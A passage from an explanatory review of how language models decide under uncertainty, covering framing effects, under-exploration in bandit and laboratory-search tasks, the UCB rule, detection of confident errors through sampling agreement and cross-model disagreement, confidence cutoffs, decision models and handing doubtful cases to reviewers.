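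According to Nanyang Technological University's *Why AI Still Makes Unpredictable Decisions*, models react sharply to small changes in a situation, often more than people do. The underlying paper, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, is more cautious in its abstract, which emphasizes stable, conservative strategies. In the experiment, GPT-4o and two Claude models each played 40 sellers, who set minimum prices in 60 auctions. Repeated runs had correlations above 0.99, and the models' prices varied much less than people's (standard deviations of 8 to 12, compared with 23). Instructions to seek or avoid risk changed the models' behavior predictably, but a good model should respond to such instructions because they change the goal.

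### Repeats and close variants

A model that gives the same answer every time to one prompt may still fail on a slightly different one. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) tested reliability both across repeated runs and across similar questions, using questions most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. They wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. From these runs, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

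The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try but averaged only 86% on the stricter measure. Most of this drop came from the variants, since requiring four correct answers to the same question lowered the average only from 96.9% to 95.5%. Requiring this for all four questions in a group would lower the average to about 83% (0.955⁴) if failures on the questions were unrelated, which is close to the actual 86%.

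Four unrelated questions of the same difficulty would therefore have given a similar result, so the drop is weak evidence that rewording confuses models. The drop does show how quickly rare errors add up when an agent must make many easy judgments in a row. The study did not test people on all four variants, but they got 90.8% of the original questions right, and at that rate they would get all four of a set of unrelated questions right only 68% of the time.

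About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, so the test is weaker evidence about decisions based on text. Kelly and colleagues also selected questions that at least one model had failed, so the error rates do not apply to everyday use.

### Human biases and reasonable reactions

The label "framing" or "anchoring" describes an error, but it explains the error only if it predicts what the model will do next, and often it doesn't. Describing outcomes as losses made the models Chandramouli and Gernand tested take more risks, but it made the models Zhang and colleagues tested more likely to advise against a risky action. In the framing experiment in *AI biases work* (2024), GPT-3.5 chose the risky option 84.9% of the time and GPT-4 only 3.4%. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tested 20 models and found each of 30 human biases in at least some of them.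 With so many biases to choose from, almost any odd pattern will resemble one.

Some models may also be reproducing an experiment they recognize. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B showed almost no framing effect until the prompt named it. The model then chose the safe option 99.4% of the time under gain wording and 37.5% under loss wording. The effect was even larger on invented scenarios, so the model was not just repeating the published figures. A human origin is more convincing for the p-value errors, because GPT-4o justified its answers by citing researchers' 5% convention.

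Reacting to wording can be reasonable if the wording carries information. "200 people are saved" may leave open what happens to the other 400, whereas "400 people die" does not. A user who asks about the chance of failure may also be especially worried about failing, so more cautious advice might suit them. But that advice is based on a guess about the user's priorities, and the answer should make this clear.

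One way to judge a reversal is to ask whether two users would still want different advice after seeing each other's prompts. If they would not, the model's confidence also matters, because a model that reverses its choice with high confidence gives neither user any reason to check its advice. *Framing Matters* (2026) counts high-confidence and low-confidence reversals separately.

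## Repeated choices and too little exploration

In most of the decisions so far, the model chose once, using the information it had. When a model chooses repeatedly, each choice also determines what it learns. For example, a shop that always shows the same advertisement never finds out whether another would sell more.

Statisticians call the simplest version of this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The chooser has several options with unknown average payoffs and picks one at a time for a fixed number of rounds. It must balance exploring options it knows little about against exploiting the one with the highest average payoff so far. Here, regret is the total payoff lost compared with picking the best option every time. Even an ideal chooser has some regret, because it can't know at the start which option is best.

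### A rule for when to explore

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each option a score, which is its average payoff plus a bonus for uncertainty, and picks the highest. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, give the standard formula:

score = Q + c × √(ln t / N).

Q is the option's average payoff so far, N is how many times the chooser has picked it, t is the total number of choices so far, and c sets how much exploration counts. An option's bonus shrinks when the chooser picks it and slowly grows while the chooser picks others. The chooser tries any untried options first.

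Suppose three buttons each pay $1 or nothing. The chooser presses each once, and only red pays. It then presses red twice more and gets nothing. With c = 1, the scores are:

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| True chance of paying | 40% | 50% | 70% |
| Average payoff after one press each | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| UCB score | 2.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Average payoff after two more presses of red | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
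| UCB score | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

A greedy chooser always picks the button with the highest average payout. Red's one lucky payout keeps its average above zero, so this chooser never presses green or blue again, even though red is the worst button and pays an average of 30 cents less per round than blue. A chooser using the UCB rule now switches to green or blue. Even if red had paid every time, this chooser would have tried another button on the twelfth press.

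### Three failures in small models

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues at JKU Linz and Google DeepMind tested Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). They had each model press one of 5, 10 or 20 colored buttons at each of 50 steps. The prompt listed the model's earlier presses and payoffs.

The models stopped exploring too early. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried 40% of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65%, and they rarely tried a new button after the first ten steps. Without written reasoning, all three tried only 25%. With 20 buttons, the largest models tried 45%.

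Trying few buttons isn't always a mistake. In the test with 20 buttons, pressing each one once takes 40% of the 50 steps, and the two larger models had lower regret than UCB. Schmied and colleagues attribute this result to the short test and consider 50 steps enough only for 5 or 10 buttons. The results with 10 buttons are therefore better evidence of too little exploration, but they also depended on how the buttons were named. The largest model tried almost 90% of them when the names were numbers instead of colors.

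The smallest model also copied whichever action was frequent in its context. The researchers took short histories of random button presses and repeated the last press up to 100 times. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the repeated button 96% of the time, and the 27-billion-parameter model chose it 14% of the time. These figures exclude cases where the repeated button was the best one seen, so copying always meant passing over a button that had done better in the prompt. The larger model mostly made the greedy choice, which was the best button seen so far.

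To test whether the largest model could follow a rule it knew, the researchers asked it to write out the UCB rule, calculate the scores and act on them. Its calculations identified the right button 87% of the time. Yet when they did, it made the greedy choice in 58% of cases and the choice its own scores favored in only 21%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 89% for the correct calculations and 64% for the greedy choices.)

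"Greedy" here means the highest-scoring button among those already tried. This can differ from the highest-scoring button overall only when that button is untried. So in all of these greedy cases, the model calculated that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried. This resembles the belief–action gap in single decisions, but here the calculation and the contradictory action were in the same response.

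### Training and forced exploration

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn higher payoffs more likely. Regret fell for both models. The share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried rose by 12 percentage points. Its rate of copying fell from 70% to 35% when the context contained at most ten repeats, but stayed high after many repeats.

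Adding 1 point during training each time the model pressed an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The bonus was large, since the buttons' average payoffs were between 0 and 1. A much simpler change, making the model press every button once before choosing freely, produced the biggest improvement. With that change, the largest model almost matched UCB without any training. It could evidently use information about the buttons once it had some, and its main weakness was collecting it.

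A good average payoff can also hide weak exploration. Chen and colleagues trained small Qwen 2.5 models on problems with five options and tested them for 300 steps. A 7-billion-parameter version rewarded for matching UCB's choices earned an average of 1.05 per step, compared with 1.04 for UCB itself. But in 9.4% of runs (6 of 64), it never picked the best option in the second half of the run, compared with 4.7% (3 of 64) for UCB. A difference this small could easily be chance.

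The trained model's written reasoning is stronger evidence. In it, the model replaced ln t in the formula with ln(N + 1), so a neglected option's bonus never grows and the model can abandon that option for good. A purely greedy program abandoned the best option in 25% of runs but still earned 1.01 per step. The untrained model never abandoned the best option but earned only 0.79 per step, because it kept spreading its choices too widely.

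### Larger models and deliberate traps

Newer models also settle on a solution early in problems where doing so leads to worse results. In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) built three search tasks with traps, which are mediocre solutions that are easy to find. In one task, the model had 36 queries to find the highest point of a hidden curve with many moderate hills and one narrow peak. GPT-5 reached 85% of the maximum on average, while a program a few lines long reached 94%. In another, where the model had to choose between branches of a tree, GPT-5 reached 77% after 60 queries and the program reached 97%.

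GPT-5 ran without its reasoning mode, but reasoning may not have helped, because GPT-5 mini did worse on both tasks with reasoning than without it. Dividing the queries among several separate runs improved the models' results, although JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this cannot help an ideal searcher on these tasks. It probably helps the models because a fresh run has no earlier results to stay close to.

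### Choosing laboratory experiments

*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven searches based on real laboratory and simulation data. In one search, each model looked for the best conditions for a chemical reaction among 1,728 combinations of base, solvent, temperature, concentration and ligand (a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst). The model proposed five experiments in each of ten rounds, and the researchers looked up the results in the existing data.

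No type of model setup matched the best statistical search method on average, though the models beat it on two of the seven datasets. This standard is demanding because the researchers identified the best method for each dataset afterwards, but the models did not clearly beat the average statistical method either.

Akke and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by having GPT-5 mini read the models' reasoning and estimate how likely they thought each ingredient or setting was to be part of the best combination. They then checked whether these probabilities identified the strongest third of the options. The AUROC was about 0.6, the Brier score about 0.30 and the expected calibration error about 0.29. The researchers interpret the last two figures as a sign of clear overconfidence, by the models or by GPT-5 mini.

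These scores are hard to interpret because the probabilities are for being the best ligand, while the outcomes are whether each ligand is strong. Suppose four of 12 ligands count as strong, and a model correctly gives the best one 100%. The other three strong ligands then get 0%, so even these perfect beliefs would have a Brier score and a calibration error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.625. The measured scores are not much worse, so they are little help in judging how good the model's beliefs were.

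The way the beliefs changed is more informative, because a sensible forecaster can't predict the direction of its own next revision. If the ligands it rates at 60% drop to 45% on average after the next results, it should have rated them lower to begin with. The models' beliefs reversed in this way in every prompt condition, which means the models gave too much weight to each small batch of results. Random errors in GPT-5 mini's readings would produce a similar pattern, but the pattern remained after the researchers corrected for them.

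The models also rarely picked informative experiments. Akke and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the result of each untested combination and how uncertain that estimate was. The language models avoided uncertain combinations even more than a greedy statistical method did, and stayed close to combinations they had already tested.

Yet 92% of the models' written reasoning mentioned exploration, and they usually tested at least one of the options they said they would explore. But their proposals were no more novel when they expressed a stronger intention to explore. For example, a model could try a new solvent but keep the rest of its best recipe, which would teach it little about the other combinations. Akke and colleagues therefore conclude that the models lack the skill to explore. This differs from Gemma 2's failure to carry out the choice it had calculated.

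Prior knowledge could make the problem worse. In the reaction search, GPT-5.4 chose a widely used ligand called X-Phos in 63.3% of its experiments and the best ligand, CgMe-PPh, in 5.6%. When the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, the model chose X-Phos 12.3% of the time and the best ligand 48.5%.

Telling the models to consider every candidate and reduce uncertainty hardly changed how much they explored. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated uncertainty closed about half the gap in exploration between them and methods that seek out uncertainty. When the researchers also removed past results from the prompt, so that the models could use them only through the tool, exploration rose to the level of a standard statistical method. Some of that increase may come from the tool itself, because it suggested the candidates. The increase also didn't measurably improve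 the search results, so when few experiments are available, exploring more isn't always worth the experiments it uses.

### A test with near-optimal results

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*. They gave five models three psychological tests, of which only the Iowa Gambling Task is a bandit problem. Players draw 80 cards from four decks. Decks A and B pay more per card than C and D, but their penalties make them worse in the long run. The score is the share of cards drawn from C and D minus the share drawn from A and B.

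All five models scored higher than the 120 people, mostly students, who took the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 also came close to UCB, but GPT-4o did not.

| | Options | Choices | Strongest models | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmied and colleagues | 5, 10 or 20 | 50 | Gemma 2 27B | UCB |
| Akke and colleagues | 301 to 159,129 | 30 to 100 | GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Statistical search methods |
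| Li and colleagues | 4 | 80 | o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | People and UCB |

Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Eighty cards allow 20 draws from each of the four decks, while 50 presses allow only five for each of ten buttons, and a laboratory search can test only a fraction of the combinations. Decks C and D are also equally good in the long run, so a player who settled on C without ever trying D could get a perfect score. The models favored one of these two decks by the end, which did not lower their scores here but could if the other deck were better.

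The models in the Iowa test were also much more capable than Gemma 2, and Schmied and colleagues found that larger models explored more. But capability can't be the whole explanation, because the newer models in the laboratory searches still explored too little.

The choice of baseline matters less than the difference in what the scores measure. People are an easier baseline than UCB, but most of the models came close to UCB too. A player who draws from a good deck gets full credit even while knowing almost nothing about the other decks, whereas Schmied and colleagues also counted how many options the model had tried.

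The names of the options can greatly change the result, even on the same task. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) gave three models a choice of three options that always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25, so trying each once was enough to find the best. The table shows regret when the options were fields to farm, from 0 (always picking the best option) to 1 (always picking the worst). The UCB algorithm scored 0.15.

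| | Best field labeled "Highest" | Random letters and digits | Best field labeled "Lowest" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Qwen3 matched UCB when the labels were neutral but did badly when they were misleading, so the same problem could suggest that it explores well or poorly, depending on the labels. Gemini was much less sensitive to these labels, but its regret rose to 0.56 in a clothing task where world knowledge favored the wrong item.

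Austin and colleagues also found that models explored much more after negative payoffs than after positive ones. The penalties in the Iowa test may therefore have helped models move away from the bad decks, and a task with only positive payoffs would not provide that help.

Replacing meaningful names with neutral ones is an easy way to check whether a model's assumptions are keeping it from exploring. It is less certain to fix the problem, because the original names may also carry useful knowledge. In the laboratory searches, models given the chemical information needed about one fewer batch of experiments on average, though the 95% confidence interval ranged from slightly more batches to 2.6 fewer.

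## Catching confident errors in use and handing them over

Researchers can measure a model's overconfidence against an answer key, which an operator using the model doesn't have. If a fraud filter blocks a payment with 95% confidence, nobody knows at that moment whether the block is right, and checking every decision would defeat the purpose of the filter. The operator has to recognize doubtful decisions by other signs and pass them to a stronger model or a person. This fails if an error shows none of these signs, or if the reviewer makes the same mistake.

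### Agreement among repeated answers

Repeated sampling misses any error that the model makes every time, and such errors are frequent on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 members of a graduate computer science course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. They drew the questions from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a mathematics competition, and asked a model each one 50 times. Ding measured agreement as the share of the 50 answers that matched the most common one.

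On GPQA, GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement with itself in 77% of cases. Its most common answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, only slightly lower than the 52% error rate across all cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed with itself less often, and its high-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time.

Asking the model more times would not remove these errors. On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer with high agreement to everyone who tested the question, even though the testers wrote their own prompts. The true share of such errors is uncertain because an average of only two or three people tested each question, and a few questions may have a faulty answer key.

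Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content in every version for only 56% of them. Shuffling the options between repeats should therefore expose some false agreement without requiring more repeats.

A small check on newer models gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 GPQA questions and was wrong on 36% of those, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agreement was more useful for saving money, because stopping as soon as the answers agreed cut the number of samples by 60% without raising the error rate.

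### Disagreement among different models

If a model keeps repeating the same mistake, a model with different training may not make it. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) use this idea to score uncertainty in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. MIT News describes the method for general readers in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*.

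Let s be the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The method uses three quantities:

- self-disagreement: A = 1 − average s between pairs of the model's own answers
- cross-model disagreement: E = average s between the model's own answers − average s between its answers and those of other models
- total uncertainty: T = A + E = 1 − average s between its answers and those of other models

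The similarity among the model's own answers cancels out of the sum, so the final score measures only how much the model's answers differ from other models' answers. Hamidieh and colleagues call A aleatoric uncertainty and E epistemic uncertainty. This is a loose use of the terms, because a model's answers can vary even on a fact that it could look up.

Suppose a model answers "Lima" every time. One of four other models also answers "Lima", and the other three each name a different city. If different cities count as unrelated, A is 0, so repeated sampling gives no reason to doubt the answer, but E and T are both 0.75. The scores would be the same whether "Lima" was wrong or was the right answer to a hard question that the other three models got wrong. If all five models answer "Lima", T is 0 whether or not the answer is correct.

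The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including trivia, arithmetic, translation and summarization. Overall, the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones was 0.746 for T and 0.707 for A. T's largest advantage over A, an AUROC difference of about 0.15, came on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Keeping only the 80% of HotpotQA answers with the lowest uncertainty gave an accuracy of 69.2% using T and 66.2% using A, so the practical benefit was modest even there.

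On SimpleQA's short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An AUROC of 0.58 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The method works best when a question has one right answer. Two good summaries of an article can differ widely, so disagreement between them is weak evidence of an error. The method can also do worse when the comparison models are weaker. Llama 3.1 8B was the most accurate of the five models at school arithmetic, and comparing it with the others lowered its AUROC from 0.727 to 0.626.

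In the main tests, the method took two answers from each of five models, which matches the total of ten answers taken from one model to calculate A. But the operator needs access to several models of similar ability, and the price depends on which models are used.

The greater limitation is that different companies' models share some errors. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as many as expected by chance. The sample is small, but it shows why agreement between two companies' models is weaker confirmation than it would be if their errors were independent.

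### Looking for reasons to be wrong

A model's written reasoning may show whether it considered what it could be missing. FutureSearch's *Measuring one way AIs lack self-awareness* compares forecasting agents on 1,367 questions about future events. The best forecaster often listed ways it could be wrong before it gave a probability. In one forecast that proved right, it gave an 84% chance that the US Congress would pass a temporary funding law, and its first argument against was that the government shutdown might last through the end of the year.

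An agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro read each explanation and ranked ten habits of good human forecasters by how prominent they were in it. Three of the habits concern what the forecaster may have missed: imagining that the forecast failed and asking why, considering how others would read the evidence, and allowing for freak events. FutureSearch added up how often each ranked in the top three. The total was 61% for the best forecaster, 15% for an agent using Claude Opus 4.6, 9% for GPT-5.4 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An explanation with two of these habits in its top three counts twice, so the share with at least one may be lower.

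FutureSearch says it does not know whether the habit causes better forecasts. The best forecaster is its own agent, which set out its strongest arguments for and against under separate headings, but other improvements in that agent's design may explain its better forecasts. Another reason for caution is that when Kaddour and colleagues told GPT-5.2-Codex to search for bugs, its confidence fell about as much on good patches as on faulty ones. A direct test would add the instruction to one forecaster and leave everything else unchanged.

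### Choosing a cutoff

Whatever the signal, the operator must decide how much doubt to accept. Usually, the operator accepts decisions when the model's confidence is at or above a cutoff and hands over the rest. The outside rule in RiskEval worked the same way but counted decisions below the cutoff as abstentions. The table shows ten invented cases in order of confidence, and its last two columns show the results of setting the cutoff at each row's confidence.

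| Case | Confidence | Model's decision | Share the model handles | Error rate among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 95% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 92% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 90% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 85% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 80% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 70% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 60% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 55% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

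An operator who can tolerate errors in 15% of accepted cases can set the cutoff at 80% and let the model handle seven cases. If the limit is 10%, the model can handle only three, because of the confident error in case 4. If the model had given case 4 a confidence of 50%, it could have handled six cases without error. A few confident errors can therefore add more review work than many low-confidence ones.

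With the cutoff at 80%, no reviewer sees case 4. To estimate how many such errors get through, the operator has to check a fairly large random sample of accepted decisions. Even if a sample of 60 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 5%.

The best cutoff also depends on how good the reviewer is. Suppose an error costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer is wrong with probability e. Accepting a decision with a probability p of being right has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, and handing it over costs c + e × L. Accepting is at least as good when

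p ≥ 1 − e − c/L.

If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, a perfect reviewer should check answers when the model's confidence is below 95%, and a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time should check them when it is below 85%. These cutoffs assume that the model's confidence is calibrated. The reviewer's error rate must also be measured on the doubtful cases, which are probably harder than average.

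### Decision models

In late 2026, several companies offered decision models, which are built for this kind of rule. A decision model takes a description of a situation, a question and a fixed list of options, and returns a probability for each option. TypeSafe AI's Jev was the first, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity followed. Typical uses include checking whether an agent may call a tool and choosing which model should handle a request.

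Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Intern-Decision*, explain how their version works. The program assigns each option a symbol, such as A or B, and the model gives every symbol a raw score z in a single pass, without writing any text. The probability of option c is then

P(c) = exp(z_c / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T),

where the sum runs over all the options k, and T is a positive number called the temperature (unrelated to the total uncertainty above). If two options score 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12% at T = 1, and 73% and 27% at T = 2. Changing T can therefore correct overconfidence without changing which option the model picks. On 96 questions with exactly known probabilities, such as rolls of dice, adjusting T reduced the expected calibration error from 0.213 to 0.089.

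A decision model gives much finer probabilities than a chat model that keeps writing "95%". However, its probabilities always add up to 100% across the listed options, so if the right option is missing, the model may still give a wrong one a high probability.

*DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether decision models respond to small details that change the right answer. It evaluated 40 models, many of them on pairs of nearly identical cases. In one pair, a product costs 476.80 Swedish kronor, and the price including shipping must be below 500.84. With a shipping fee of 24.03 the total is 500.83, so the answer is "yes". With a fee of 24.05 it is 500.85, so the answer is "no". Perplexity's model gave "yes" a probability of 86% in the first case and 84% in the second. The drop was in the right direction, but the model still answered "yes" both times.

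Cloudflare's Clef 27B often showed this pattern. In 78.6% of 2,400 pairs of yes-or-no questions, it gave "yes" a higher probability for the question where "yes" was correct. But with a cutoff of 0.5 for answering "yes", it got both answers right in only 25.0% of pairs, no better than random guessing. For Perplexity's model, the figures were 92.3% and 74.1%.

Moving the cutoff raised Clef's score only to 30.6%, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the best single cutoff. Clef's probabilities must vary more between pairs than within them. For example, if Clef gives 9% and 8% in one pair and 70% and 60% in another, no single cutoff separates the cases in both pairs. Operators also see each case without its near-twin, so they can't directly use Clef's correct ordering of the two. However, Clef would probably do better on everyday decisions, because the benchmark is designed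 to include many cases right at the boundary.

Models with similar accuracy can also differ in how safe a cutoff is. Kev 27B and JEV-27B both answered about 70% of the benchmark's main items correctly. With a cutoff of 0.9, Kev would accept 341 of every 1,000 items and get 21 of them wrong, while JEV would accept 474 and get 53 wrong.

If the operator can tolerate a 5% error rate, Perplexity's model could handle 72.3% of the items, Kev 35.2% and Clef 14.5%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers used the right answers to set a separate cutoff for each type of task. StartLux, the company behind the benchmark, also built the two top-ranked models, so an independent test would be valuable.

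### The same cutoff in different languages

A single cutoff can also treat users unequally. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models had to identify what the user wanted, with a cutoff of 90% for automatic replies. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly recognized a question about the time in three languages, but its probability was 98% in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so only the English speaker would get an automatic reply.

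Overall, gpt-6-luna handled 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. Some of this difference is justified, because the models made more mistakes in most other languages and should have been less confident. To reduce the effect of accuracy, Yao and colleagues compared requests that a model got right in both English and another language, and found that the English version still cleared the cutoff more often, by 8.6 to 11.7 points on average depending on the model.

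The gap causes delay rather than wrong actions, since at most 8.2% of accepted requests were wrong in any language. With gpt-6-luna, 32% of all Swahili requests would go to a person even though the model had understood them, compared with 22% in English. An ordinary calibration check would have missed the problem because gpt-6-luna's expected calibration error was about the same in every language.

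Separate cutoffs for each language did not close the gap. Yao and colleagues set each cutoff to allow a 5% error rate on half of the requests and applied it to the other half. English coverage was still 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. The error rate on the new requests averaged just over 5%, but for any one language it exceeded the 5% limit about half the time. An operator who must stay below a limit therefore needs to leave a margin when setting the cutoff.

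Translating every request into English before giving it to the model worked much better, reducing the gap at the 0.9 cutoff to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. English still had an advantage when the researchers instead fitted the cutoffs to the 5% error limit.

### Passing doubtful cases to another model

Handing a case to another model helps if the first model is wrong and the second is right, and does harm if the reverse is true. The gain in correct answers is the number of errors the second model fixes minus the number of right answers it spoils. (The next section covers a variant that routes cases between two specially trained models.)

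In a test by Zhu and colleagues, a small model answered 82 of 111 difficult questions correctly (73.9%). When they passed its 42 low-confidence answers to a larger model, Atria-Dawn-Preview, the total rose to 97 (87.4%). They tested only one confidence cutoff, so the result does not show how much of this gain fewer handovers would have achieved.

Ding found no such benefit. Passing low-agreement questions to larger models in the GPT-4.1 family gave at most 36% accuracy, while using the middle model for everything gave 40%. The largest model alone scored only 33%, so it was the wrong model to send difficult questions to. (These figures are well below the GPQA scores above and seem to be averages over both tests.) A larger model is not always a better judge, so an operator should compare the two models on the doubtful cases before passing questions from one to the other.

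Zhang, Yu and Zhang (2026) therefore argue in *EpiArb* that a signal should find the errors the second model will fix, which are not always the cases where the first model is least certain. Their method examines some internal components of Clef-flash, a 9-billion-parameter decision model. These components compare each option with the text before the model combines everything into a final choice. A short but decisive clause, such as a note that someone's access has expired, may influence the components but lose that influence when the model combines everything. If the components favor a different option from the final choice, or are split between options, the case is a candidate for handover.

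On 481 artificial questions about matters such as security policies and refunds, Clef-flash alone got 413 right (85.9%). Handing 20% of the questions to a 35-billion-parameter reasoning model raised accuracy to 98.3%, within half a point of the accuracy from handing over every question. In some cases, the method also switched Clef-flash's answer to the option its internal components favored, without calling the larger model. Choosing which questions to hand over by the gap between the top two options' scores was about 2.5 points less accurate (12 questions).

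The advantage depends on the kind of error. The internal components favored the right answer on 15 of the 23 security policy questions that Clef-flash got wrong, but on only 5 of the 32 arithmetic questions it got wrong. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which companies that sell only an online service do not provide.

The same study shows that more reasoning does not guarantee a better second opinion. On a set of phishing emails, a reasoning model was 23.7 points less accurate than Clef-flash. To save money, Zhang and colleagues used a reasoning model with only 8 billion parameters in their experiments on public datasets, so a larger model might not have done worse.

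A model can also handle an uncertain case itself by reasoning further. One version of StartLux's decision model reasons in writing whenever its top probability is below 0.9. Reasoning raised the share of *DecisionPivot* groups with every answer right from 75.4% to 86.9%. On the benchmark's collection of public tests, however, the model used reasoning on two-thirds of the items and scored slightly lower than without it (58.9 compared with 59.4).

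### Whether a person will catch the error

Many systems send doubtful cases to a person, who may see the model's answer before forming a view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines how wrong answers from an AI model affect people's judgment. In five experiments, 3,132 online participants were given six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from the model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this model almost always got wrong.

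| | Without AI advice | With AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer (one experiment, 310 people) | 44% | 3% |
| Answered correctly (all conditions without money at stake) | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Average confidence, from 0 to 100 (another experiment, no money at stake) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

The fall from 44% to 3% was the largest of the five. The smallest, from 17% to 1%, came in the experiment that also asked people how confident they were, which may have encouraged guessing. The drop in accuracy shows that the advice led some people to give up answers they would otherwise have got right. If it had only turned "I don't know" into wrong answers, the share of correct answers would have stayed the same.

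Financial incentives helped a little in one experiment, where participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and were reminded of this at every question. Among those with access to AI advice, the share of "I don't know" responses rose from 2% to 8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 11% to 16%. The remaining 76% of their responses were wrong, so they lost an average of 6 cents per question. People under the same rules without AI advice answered "I don't know" to 41% of the questions, got 27% right, and lost about half a cent per question.

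These results do not show how often people follow bad advice in ordinary use. Marcoccia and colleagues tested only advice that was almost always wrong by design, and participants who were used to accurate answers from AI may have had good reason to expect them here. The participants were also answering trivia questions for small sums, whereas a professional reviewer would have relevant training and might know that the system had flagged the case as doubtful.

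The experiments are still relevant to handover, because with a good signal, reviewers get the cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and when no money was at stake, "I don't know" responses fell from 35% to 1%. A reviewer's screen that opens with the model's answer could have a similar effect. Asking reviewers to record their own judgment first would avoid this, though it takes more of their time.

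If reviewers do see the model's answer, they should also see how uncertain it is. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study in which people generally overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers, but judged it better when the wording expressed uncertainty. Such wording helps only if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. A confident error that reaches a reviewer through a random check will be worded confidently, so it matters most in those cases that the reviewer makes an independent judgment before seeing the answer.

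## Repairing decisions by explicit calculation and by training

Handing doubtful cases to a reviewer doesn't change how the model decides. Developers can also try to improve the decision itself, either by having a program weigh the options using probabilities and preferences from the model, or by training the model to decide better.

### Calculating the choice step by step

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, developed an early method of the first kind. The user supplies a goal, a list of options and background information, such as a report on the fruit market. The method then has four steps:

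1. The model lists unknown factors that could affect the goal, such as the weather, and a few possible values for each.
2. The model rates each value on a six-step scale from "very likely" to "very unlikely". A program converts the ratings to numbers and scales them so that the probabilities for each factor add up to 100%.
3. The program draws random scenarios using these probabilities and pairs each one with every option. The model ranks batches of these pairs by how well they serve the user's goal, and the program converts the rankings to utilities.
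4. The program averages the utilities for each option and picks the option with the highest average.

The program gets utilities from rankings by fitting a formula in which the chance of ranking pair i above pair j is exp(u_i) / (exp(u_i) + exp(u_j)), where u is the utility. Equal utilities give a 50% chance, and a gap of 2 gives the pair with the higher utility an 88% chance of being ranked first.

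Suppose a farmer is choosing between avocados and pears, and the only unknown is whether there will be a drought.

| | Utility in a normal year (70%) | Utility in a drought (30%) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avocados | 100 | 20 | 76 |
| Pears | 70 | 60 | 67 |

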